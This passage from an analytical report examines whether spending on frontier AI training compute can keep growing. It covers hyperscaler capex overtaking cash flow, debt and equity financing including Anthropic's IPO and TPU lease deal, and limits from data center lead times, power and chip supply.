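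Spending can keep growing after a particular trend ends. After OpenAI's trend stalled, the cost of the largest language models rose by a factor of about 3.5 a year from 2020. A forecaster in 2021 who expected spending to stay flat because the earlier trend had ended would have underestimated it by a factor of 50 to 100 within four years.

### If AI pays for itself

The ceilings above come mostly from public projects that earned nothing. But a company that expects $2 of revenue for every $1 it invests has no reason to stop at any particular share of GDP, as long as it can raise the money. Carey's ceiling for private spending has already proved too low for this reason. He set it at $20 billion, and Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 alone was almost four times that.

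In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected total AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030, with a single cluster costing more than $1 trillion by the end of the decade. He thought revenue would pay for much of this. For example, if a third of Microsoft Office's roughly 350 million paying subscribers bought an AI add-on for $100 a month, the add-on would bring in about $140 billion a year. He also expected the US government to treat AI as a matter of national survival, and pointed out that countries at war have borrowed more than their annual output.

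His forecasts have held up well so far. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, though not all of it on AI. He expected the largest cluster of 2026 to have about a million H100 equivalents, and Colossus 2 had 1.5 million in November. However, spending would have to double every year from his 2026 figure to reach $8 trillion in 2030. That total would be about a quarter of US GDP and seven times what financial analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend.

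Each of his two sources of money depends on something that has not happened yet. Revenue can support trillions of dollars in spending only if AI does a large share of the economy's work and the companies that build it keep much of the proceeds. Competition could pass most of the gains on to customers, as it did with railways and fiber. Wartime borrowing shows how much a state can raise when it fears defeat, but no government has yet spent that much on AI. A program of Apollo's size would add less than a fifth to what the four companies already spend.

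Aschenbrenner also thought the growth could not go on indefinitely. He regarded a $1 trillion cluster as close to the limit of what companies, or even countries, could afford, and expected spending to grow only about as fast as GDP after that. He put the ceiling at about 3% of GDP instead of 1%, which by the formula lets the growth continue for about a year longer at 0.54 OOM per year, or 16 months longer at 0.38.

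A more radical objection is that AI could make the economy itself grow much faster. GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 economic model of AI automation, has no fixed spending ceiling. In the model, investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, and automation raises output, part of which is reinvested. The model computes the investment path that makes people best off over time. With the default settings, that path includes investing tens of trillions of dollars right away, far more than anyone was planning.

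The reasoning behind that result holds even if AI is unlikely to succeed. Workers around the world earn more than $50 trillion a year. A 10% chance of automating a tenth of that work would be worth more than $500 billion a year in expectation, which could justify an up-front investment several times as large. On this view, investors who stop at 1% of GDP are too cautious.

But GATE calculates how much investment would be worthwhile, not how much investors will supply. In its basic form, the model assumes a single planner who invests for society as a whole and knows in advance how much compute automation requires. Real investors do not know this, and each receives only part of the benefit. Tens of trillions of dollars is also about what the world invests each year in everything, including housing, factories and roads. The gap between the model's optimal investment and actual spending may mean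 that investors are making a historic mistake or that the model assumes returns that are too high, and spending data alone cannot show which.

Faster economic growth also delays the date less than one might expect. If AI raised economic growth to 30% a year (0.11 OOM), far beyond anything a large economy has sustained, the time before a run costs 1% of GDP would rise from 7.3 years to 10.5 at the middle growth rate for training costs, and from 5.2 to 6.6 at the fastest. For a run never to reach 1% of GDP, the economy would have to grow as fast as training costs, at least doubling every year. Carey had similarly concluded that the faster trend of 2018 could last much more than a decade only if output grew tenfold or more each year.

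AI progress also comes from better algorithms, which let developers do more with each operation. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, estimated that companies the size of today's largest technology firms could pay for about a million times the effective compute of GPT-4 without government help. Effective compute includes the gains from better algorithms. A ceiling on spending would therefore slow the growth of AI capabilities less than the growth of training cost, as long as algorithms kept improving when developers could no longer afford much larger experiments.

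## How the growth is financed, and when finance gives out

A company can pay for a data center with the cash its business generates, or it can borrow or sell new shares. Until about the end of 2024, the hyperscalers paid for almost everything with their own cash. In 2026 their capex rose above the cash their businesses generate, so capex growth now depends partly on lenders and shareholders.

### From customers to lenders

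The money comes first from people and businesses that pay to use AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue at an annual rate of about $105 billion in August 2026, and cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion for the whole generative AI market. More than 11,900 Anthropic customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

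Developers pay much of this revenue to their compute suppliers. Anthropic spent about 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Cloud companies collect these payments over several years but must buy the chips and buildings upfront, increasingly with money from lenders and shareholders.

Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Anthropic planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia when it went public, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Google also supplies Anthropic with chips, so part of its investment can come back as revenue. This is harmless as long as Anthropic's own customers eventually cover the cost, but it makes a supplier's sales a less reliable measure of demand.

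### Capex overtakes operating cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it pays for investment, and free cash flow is what remains after subtracting capex. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared its 70% growth trend for the capex of five hyperscalers with a trend fitted to their operating cash flow over the same quarters. Operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year, or 0.09 orders of magnitude (OOM). The two trend lines crossed around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow fit earlier put the crossing between the second and fourth quarters, and seasonal adjustment delayed it by about a quarter.

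Third-quarter results, which 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, compiled for most of these companies, show that the crossing had happened by then.

| Company | Crossing on Epoch AI's trends | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | before June 2026 | – |
| Amazon | about mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | first quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
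| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

The four companies with third-quarter figures fell a combined $26 billion short of covering their capex. Over the first nine months of 2026, all five companies generated $542.9 billion in cash, according to a Reuters count in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. That was $14 billion less than their capex, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier.

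Operating cash flow grew 29% in a year, faster than its trend, but capex doubled, so capex passed operating cash flow about half a year early at Alphabet and a full year early at Meta. Some of the shortfall may be temporary. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up stocks of its own chips for sale, and Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter. Microsoft's surplus also makes its finances look stronger than they are, because it relies more than the others on finance leases, which involve little cash at signing.

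A company with negative free cash flow has to run down its savings, borrow or issue shares to keep building at the same pace. It can still be profitable, as all five companies were when Epoch AI made its comparison, because companies deduct the cost of a data center from profit over the years it is in use.

If both of Epoch AI's growth rates continued, the share of capex that outside money has to cover t years after the crossing would be

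outside share = 1 − (1.23 / 1.70)^t

This gives 28% after one year, 48% after two and 62% after three. The table converts these shares into dollars, using a round $800 billion for both capex and operating cash flow in 2026. For comparison, it includes the analyst consensus in Vanguard's series.

| Year | Operating cash flow, growing 23% | Capex, growing 70% | Outside money needed | Consensus capex | Outside money needed |
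|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.98 trillion | $1.36 trillion | $0.38 trillion | about $1.1 trillion | about $0.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.21 trillion | $2.31 trillion | $1.10 trillion | $1.1–1.2 trillion | none |
| 2029 | $1.49 trillion | $3.93 trillion | $2.44 trillion | $1.1–1.2 trillion | none |

If the trend continued, the five companies would need to raise $1.1 trillion from outside in 2028, more than their total debt in mid-2026. If they borrowed all $3.9 trillion needed over three years at 5%, interest would take about 13% of their operating cash flow in 2029. At 2026's growth rates, the shares of spending financed from outside would be even higher, at 36%, 59% and 73%.

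This calculation's weak point is that it treats cash flow as independent of capex. The companies are building data centers to increase their cash flow, so it may grow faster than 23% once the new capacity opens. But the outside share will keep rising until cash flow grows as fast as capex.

Running out of outside money would slow the growth of compute but not end it. If the companies raised none, capex could grow only as fast as operating cash flow. With price-performance also improving by 0.17 OOM per year, the computing power of the chips they buy would grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year. The industry's purchases have been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year.

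### Debt, share sales and leases

The companies first freed up cash by paying shareholders less. The five spent $13.6 billion on share buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, down from $81.8 billion a year earlier, and Alphabet and Meta bought back none. That freed $68 billion, but they cannot free as much again, because only $13.6 billion of buybacks and $37 billion of dividends are left to cut.

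They have also borrowed more. According to FactSet (2026), the yearly increase in the five companies' debt equalled 9% of their capex in fiscal year 2024 and 32% in the year to mid-2026, when their total debt was about $700 billion. Large technology companies have started selling shares again, after a long period in which they hardly did so.

| Company | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | initial public offering (IPO) and private placements, November 2026 | over $107 billion |
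| Meta | planned share sale | $97.5 billion |
| Alphabet | share sale, June 2026 | $84.75 billion |
| SpaceX | IPO, June 2026 | $75 billion |
| Oracle | $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of shares, fiscal year 2026 | $48 billion |
| Amazon | one bond issue | $25 billion |
| Microsoft | reported plan for a bond issue | $25 billion |

Anthropic's IPO alone raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier stock market debut, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Not all the money in the table pays for computing. Alphabet set aside $40 billion of its share program mainly for taxes on employees' share awards, and Anthropic's founders received about $2 billion for shares of their own. The chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which all sell to AI data centers, are supporting Meta's planned sale, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Finance.ua's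 *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

The four share sales total about $365 billion, close to what the five hyperscalers would need in 2027 if the trend continued. Only two of the four sellers are hyperscalers, however. Investors would have to match a record year's total for the hyperscalers alone, and then supply three times as much in 2028.

Hyperscalers also commit money through leases, which capex figures largely miss. A hyperscaler can rent a data center that another company built with borrowed money, and pay for it over many years. FactSet counts about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that are not yet on the five companies' balance sheets. If the companies lease a larger share of their capacity, capex could level off while construction continues at the same pace, so flat capex would not by itself prove a slowdown.

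Most of the five could borrow much more. Four have debt of roughly one year's earnings or less, before interest, tax and depreciation. Oracle is the exception, largely because it has contracted to build capacity for OpenAI. On July 9 the rating agency S&P lowered Oracle to BBB−, the lowest grade above speculative, citing its capex, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Oracle plans to raise about $40 billion in fiscal year 2027, less than the year before, and to issue no more debt in calendar 2026.

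### What the developers spend and earn

Much of the hyperscalers' borrowing depends on future payments from AI developers. Epoch AI puts the growth in compute spending at 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times at OpenAI. Companies with ordinary revenue growth could not sustain those rates, but revenue at both developers has kept up so far. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, about as fast as its compute spending. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, growing much faster than its compute spending.

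The revenue levels of Anthropic and OpenAI are not strictly comparable. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share, as You and Bye point out. The growth rates should be more reliable if the fraction of sales made through cloud platforms has not changed much.

According to Anthropic's filing, its compute and infrastructure expenses in the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than in the same months of 2025, which implies an increase from $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion. Revenue rose about twelvefold to $33.2 billion. Compute and infrastructure therefore cost $0.57 per dollar of revenue, down from about $1.60 a year earlier.

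That improvement stopped in the third quarter. Compute took 55 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 and 58 cents in the third quarter, partly because Anthropic bought so much capacity at short notice. Revenue grew 145% from the first quarter to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, correctly reported this as a slowdown, though 47% a quarter is still a factor of 4.6 a year.

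The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but most of this came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments as the company became more valuable. The net loss is therefore a poor measure of its ability to pay for computing. The third-quarter operating loss, which excludes these revaluations, was $567 million.

OpenAI depends more on investors. Epoch AI puts its 2026 compute spending at $50 billion, three times the 2025 figure. Unnamed sources cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* said that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $50 billion by October and that the company projected $70 billion by the end of the year. But annualized revenue was about $20 billion in January, so full-year revenue is probably closer to $40 billion. OpenAI would then be spending around $1.25 on compute for each dollar of revenue.

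Developers have also promised to spend far more than they now earn. Anthropic's commitments total $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, which is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The commitments extend to 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Spread evenly, they would cost about $47 billion a year, little more than Anthropic already spends. But more of the money is probably due in the earlier years, because contracts for computing equipment tend to be much shorter. If the payments were spread over ten years, they would be about $90 billion a year, compared with current annualized revenue of $68 billion.

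### How Anthropic borrowed against future revenue

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its revenue was then running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt from outside investors for the plan, and concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

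About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company created for this one deal, rather than Anthropic, borrows the money from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can recover some of their money by having the chips sold.

Broadcom, which earns money when Google deploys more TPUs, guarantees most of the debt. Its maximum exposure is reportedly $29 billion. The debt has three parts, and investors in the third are repaid last.

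| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

The guarantee is worth at most the 2.75 percentage point difference between the last two parts, because investors in part B also take on the risk of being repaid later. On $24 billion, the guarantee would save up to $660 million a year in interest. Investors also provided $4.5 billion without any guarantee, which matters more for Anthropic's access to credit.

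Before construction began, investors lent another $15.2 billion for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the data centers to supply Anthropic, and Google guarantees part of the rent. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York, the debt carries 7.75% interest even with Google's guarantee, which suggests that lenders saw considerable risk of delay or default.

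The five-year lease shows how much these investors were relying on growth. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at about 6% interest costs roughly $8 billion a year, nearly all of Anthropic's annual revenue when it announced the plan. By the third quarter of 2026, the same payments would have taken only about 12% of its revenue. Investors had agreed to much of the financing before that growth, so the deal is stronger evidence of their willingness to lend than a loan to the larger Anthropic would be.

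Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to repeat the arrangement to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI as well as Anthropic by 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would take almost $700 billion of debt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion, its exposure could approach $600 billion, less whatever the developers had already repaid. A guarantee makes lending easier only while investors trust the guarantor, so the method may fail long before private lenders run out of money.

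Another objection is that the risks are correlated. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might be unable to pay just when the resale value of its chips collapsed. Google and Broadcom would also be losing sales when investors called on their guarantees. After Epoch AI published its analysis, Google's parent company reported negative free cash flow. None of these financing structures has been through a downturn.

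Epoch AI's conclusion has held up in the few months since. Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78. The proceeds would cover its entire compute bill for about 13 months, even if the bill kept growing fourfold a year and the company earned nothing. This supports the claim that finance is not the immediate limit. It is much weaker evidence about 2028, when the bill would be 16 times as large as in 2026 if the trend continued.

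### The slowdown in OpenAI's own projections

OpenAI's internal spending forecasts imply that its compute will grow at roughly the historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using the company's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information had reported in September 2025. They converted the spending into operations by assuming that computation keeps getting cheaper at its 2018–2025 rate.

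They then estimated how this would delay AI capabilities, measured by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon and C the compute used for training. A measures how efficient the algorithms are, and E is the compute used for experiments. The second equation means that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, but need more and more of them as the easy ideas run out. If experimental compute grows at a constant rate, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. Training and experimental compute are assumed to grow together, so

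growth in time horizon = s · (1 + λ/β) · growth in compute

where s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimated s at about 0.45. With a value of 0.95 for λ/β from another study, the horizon grows nearly as fast as compute. More importantly, if growth in compute halves, so does growth in the horizon.

Under OpenAI's projections, a model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. Delays are longer for more demanding milestones because more of the progress toward them takes place after the slowdown.

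If spending stopped growing entirely, compute would grow at 0.17 OOM per year instead of 0.70. By the same proportionality, a horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then double roughly every 29 months.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models of different sizes trained with the same algorithms. A single value of s explained 91% of the variation in time horizons that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. But returns seemed to level off for the largest models. When the forecast includes this effect, the delay to week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

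The assumption that experiments are the bottleneck matters most. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress speeds up without more hardware. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth still reduces horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. If AI systems took over research and needed fewer experiments, a shortage of money for chips could delay progress much less.

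The forecast also assumes that horizons double every seven months. At that rate, they would take almost a year to grow from 5 hours to 16, but METR's recent measurements show the same increase in roughly half a year. At the faster pace, models would reach month-long tasks before 2028, and a slowdown in spending would come too late to delay this. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative.

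### Plans for 2027 and the flat consensus

The companies' plans for 2027 point to further growth. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that its capex would be "meaningfully more" than the $220 billion planned for 2026, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years*. Alphabet has also signalled an increase. SpaceX plans to raise its capex from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, more than any hyperscaler plans to spend in 2026. The 2027 figure is almost four times what SpaceX raised in its IPO, so the plan depends on much more finance.

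王 reports that the industry expects the large technology companies to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027. If this figure covers the four largest hyperscalers, their spending would grow by almost 80%, slightly faster than Epoch AI's trend. The analyst consensus is lower, at about $1.1 trillion, even though it includes Oracle, and it stays nearly flat from then until 2030.

Analysts have repeatedly underestimated capex during this boom. FactSet notes that they kept raising their estimates as companies raised their guidance, and kept pushing back the year of peak growth. In July 2026 it reported that analysts expected more than $900 billion by fiscal year 2028, well below the current consensus for 2027. Even short-range forecasts have been poor. Amazon's third-quarter capex was $77.3 billion, about $20 billion above analysts' expectations.

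One likely reason is that analysts keep their forecasts close to company guidance, which rarely covers more than a year ahead. The consensus flattens at about the point where that guidance ends, so the flat stretch may reflect a lack of information as much as a considered view that spending will stop growing. OpenAI's projections could have the same weakness, since a company has little reason to plan for spending it does not yet know how to finance.

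Past forecasts were too low, but the next one may not be. Forecasters who underestimate a rise can still be right about when it ends, and the consensus forecast that spending will flatten has not yet been tested. That forecast also fits the companies' finances well. If operating cash flow keeps growing 23% a year, it would cover the consensus level of capex from 2028 on. S&P similarly expects six large spenders, the five hyperscalers and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. The consensus is roughly the level of spending at which the companies can fund themselves again, while the log-linear trend requires investors to supply more than twice as much each year.

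JPMorgan expects global spending on AI infrastructure to reach $900 billion in 2026 and $5.5 trillion by 2030. If the larger figure is a total for the five years, spending would average $1.15 trillion a year over the remaining four, close to the consensus. If it is the spending in 2030 alone, growth would be 57% a year. Predicted spending for 2030 could therefore differ almost fivefold depending on which reading is right.

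### What would break the trend

Revenue could grow more slowly than spending. The best indicator of this is developers' compute spending per dollar of revenue. Anthropic's revenue has to grow 41% a quarter to keep pace with a compute bill that quadruples each year, and it grew 47% in the third quarter. Price cuts could push revenue growth below 41% even while usage rises. OpenAI has already cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it might make further cuts.

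Cloud companies' revenue is already growing more slowly than their capex. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud had combined revenue of about $110 billion in the third quarter, 56% more than a year earlier, while capex at the four largest hyperscalers rose 84%. This gap can last for a while because equipment bought now will earn revenue for years, but several more quarters like this would suggest that customers are not filling the new capacity.

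Credit could become more expensive or harder to get. If spending stayed on trend and the hyperscalers borrowed to cover the whole gap, their debt would rise from about 0.9 times a year's operating cash flow to 1.8 times by the end of 2028. According to FactSet, the usual threshold for downgrading the four stronger companies is debt, minus cash, of 1.0 to 1.5 times yearly earnings. Reserves and share sales would delay the problem somewhat, but the companies could not follow the trend for long on debt alone without losing their current ratings.

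Bond sales would show such a change early. Investors ordered 2.5 times the amount on offer in Amazon's recent $25 billion bond sale, which is still plenty of demand but less than the 3.2 times for its March issue. A wider gap between interest rates on guaranteed and unguaranteed debt would be more serious. So would a downgrade of Oracle to speculative grade, because many funds cannot hold speculative debt.

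A large customer might also fail to honor its commitments. Cloud companies have sold enormous amounts of future capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic, and they often have to keep paying for it longer than their customers do. Oracle has signed data center leases of 15 to 19 years, while Anthropic leases its TPUs for only five years. If a customer cut its purchases, the cloud company would have to find other users for the capacity until its own lease ended.

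Trouble of this kind would probably show up first as a renegotiated contract, or as Broadcom or Google taking over payments it had guaranteed. Falling rents and resale prices for older chips would be another warning, because lenders could then recover less after a default. In July 2026, prices for Nvidia's H100 and even the older A100 were holding up well. FactSet attributes this partly to a shortage of computing, so prices could drop quickly once supply catches up.

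Investors have already begun to react badly to higher capex. After the third-quarter results, Alphabet's shares fell more than 12%, their worst one-day fall ever, and Amazon's dropped as much as 7% after hours. Meta's shares also fell after earnings that had looked strong at first glance (Phillips 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Investors responded better to Microsoft, which had spent less than planned and still had cash left over.

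Lower share prices do not directly stop companies from raising money. Before Anthropic's IPO, prospective buyers reduced their estimates of its value from as much as $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion. Raising $107 billion would require selling about 5% of the company at the higher value and 8% at the lower, so it could still raise what it wanted. Lower share prices affect spending mainly through managers, who may choose a smaller budget to avoid another fall. None of the four largest hyperscalers has yet cut its plans for this reason. The next test will be their guidance for 2027, due with their results early that year.

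## When more money does not buy larger training runs

Even if investors supply all the money the trend requires, the cost of the largest training run could still fall below the trend. Data centers and chip factories take years to build, a single run cannot use more chips than exist, and developers may prefer to use their compute for other things. In each case, total spending can keep rising while the largest run grows more slowly.

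### Waiting for capacity

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would soon slow because larger projects take longer. Investors do not know what a much larger model will earn, so they might pay for a tenfold increase and see what the resulting product earns before deciding on the next one. The lead time, from deciding to build capacity to using it, also grows with each increase. A company that needs a thousand chips can rent them within days, but one that needs tens of millions may have to wait for a new chip factory.

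| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

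These estimates imply that each tenfold increase adds a little over a year. Epoch AI rounds this to a year, but when it discusses objections, it treats eight months as its estimate and calls four months plausible.

In a simple model, longer lead times slow the growth of compute even if every round of investment succeeds. If investors increase the scale tenfold in each round and wait for the results before starting the next, compute grows by 1/L orders of magnitude per year, where L is the lead time in years. Compute grows tenfold a year with a lead time of one year, by a factor of 3.2 with two years, and by a factor of 2.2 with three.

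Epoch AI applied its argument to OpenAI, which it estimated had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but allowing for longer lead times delays this to around 2035. Adding a single one-year delay for each tenfold increase in scale would only move the date to about 2032. The other three years or so come from letting the delays accumulate as the scale grows.

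The slowdown has not shown up in spending so far. OpenAI expects its compute bill to triple in 2026, and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Investors have lent against future revenue, so developers can start the next project before they know what the last one earned. Investors' willingness to fund this growth has limits. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers did not take the plan seriously.

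Current figures also reflect earlier decisions. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that part of hyperscaler capex goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity. If companies became more cautious at the end of 2026, the effect might not appear in their training runs until 2028.

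### Build times and late deliveries

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that gigawatt-scale data centers take about 2.1 years to build. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years, and the 1-year figure is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

Epoch AI measures these times from the first visible land clearing to when the site reaches 1 gigawatt of power capacity. The dates are approximate because they come from satellite images, permits and company statements. The measure leaves out planning, fundraising and obtaining permits, so the full lead time is longer.

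There is little sign yet that the largest sites are taking longer to build, although the argument predicts that they will. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data center to reach more than 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects the site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of Colossus 2.

According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. But it rises in jumps. In posts reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI expected no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the trend. A developer that trains at a single site could therefore go a year without being able to run a larger training run, even if investors are offering more money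 than ever.

Microsoft reported on October 28, 2026 that it had spent $45.2 billion on capex and finance leases in the third quarter, less than the $50 billion it had planned, according to udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said other companies were late in delivering some computing capacity, and she expected part of it to arrive in the first half of 2027. Revenue from the Azure cloud service had grown 48% in a year, so weak demand was not the cause.

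A quarter like this looks the same in a spending series as a decision to spend less. The two causes can also overlap when a supplier builds late because it cannot borrow cheaply. Microsoft rents much of this capacity from young cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, and investors were already worried that rising interest rates would make borrowing too expensive for such firms.

Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets such as chips also grew much faster than its total capex. Hood said these assets made up about 75% of the quarter's spending, up from 50% a year earlier. Total capex rose about 30%, so spending on these assets almost doubled.

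### Power, chips and memory

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) examined four limits on training runs: electric power, chip production, training data and the time it takes to move data between chips. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chip production were the tightest limits. A run of that size would use 400 times the compute of Grok 4. If the largest run grew fivefold each year from Grok 4, it would reach this limit in spring 2029.

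Power now looks like more of a local limit than a national one. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that AI data centers in the United States will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average US power generation and 2.5% of China's, but about half of France's and 90% of the UK's. A country with a small grid can still host a few gigawatt-scale sites. Within the United States, developers have to build where power is available, which limits the size of any one site more than the total.

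In 2025, the bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (which joins memory and processor into one unit), not the processor itself, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 and that its customers were still asking for more.

The analyst Dylan Patel, quoted by Longport, expects lithography machines to become the final limit. The Dutch company ASML makes about 70 of the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, each year. Patel expects it to make about 80 a year soon and thinks it is unlikely to make more than 100 a year by 2030. Going from 70 to 100 in four years would be growth of only 9% a year.

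The number of chips can grow faster than that, because the machines stay in use for many years and chipmakers can shift capacity from phones to AI. Supply can also jump when a new design arrives. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the combined computing power of those shipments doubled.

When the supply of compute cannot keep up with demand, extra spending mostly raises prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of an hour of GPU time rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. At that price, a fixed budget buys about 23% less compute. More expensive memory similarly raises the price of new chips. In such a period, the cost of the largest training run can stay on trend while the amount of compute it uses falls below trend.

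### A training run that outgrows the chip supply

In episode 37 of AXRP (2024), the host asked Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla whether any other input in the economy was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, and Sevilla could not think of one. Anything that grows that fast has to start small compared with the supply it draws on, and if the growth continues, it soon takes up a large share of that supply.

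Chip supply was not a problem for AI in 2023. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew by a factor of about 6 as Nvidia's H100 came to market, faster than training compute grew. Since 2024 it has grown by a factor of only 2.5 a year. There are signs of further slowing, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and thinks they may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

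If training compute keeps growing by a factor of 5 a year, the largest run's share of newly sold compute doubles every year:

share after t years = share now × (5 / 2.5)ᵗ = share now × 2ᵗ

Training Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million H100-hours, which would occupy about 112,000 H100s for three months. Chipmakers sold the equivalent of roughly 4 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025, so the run would have needed roughly 3% of them. If that share doubled every year, a single run would need every new chip after about five years.

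This assumes that both growth rates hold, that runs last three months and use their chips about as efficiently as Grok 4's training run did, and that only chips sold in the same quarter are available. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Years until the run reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| Base case | 5.1 |
| The run lasts six months instead of three | 6.1 |
| The run can use every AI chip in the world, about five times one quarter's sales | 7.4 |
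| No run can take more than a quarter of new chips | 3.1 |
| Newly sold compute grows 3 times a year | 6.9 |
| Training compute grows 4 times a year | 7.5 |
| Training compute grows 6 times a year | 4.0 |

Even if the run used every AI chip ever sold, the date would be little more than two years later. Like the spending ceiling, this limit gives only the latest possible date, and growth may already have slowed. If no developer has trained a larger model than Grok 4, the largest run's share has fallen to about 1%, and the limit is again more than six years away.

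Developers compete for chips, so no single training run will use close to all of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users. The last column shows each estimate as a share of the 16 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were operating worldwide.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
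|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
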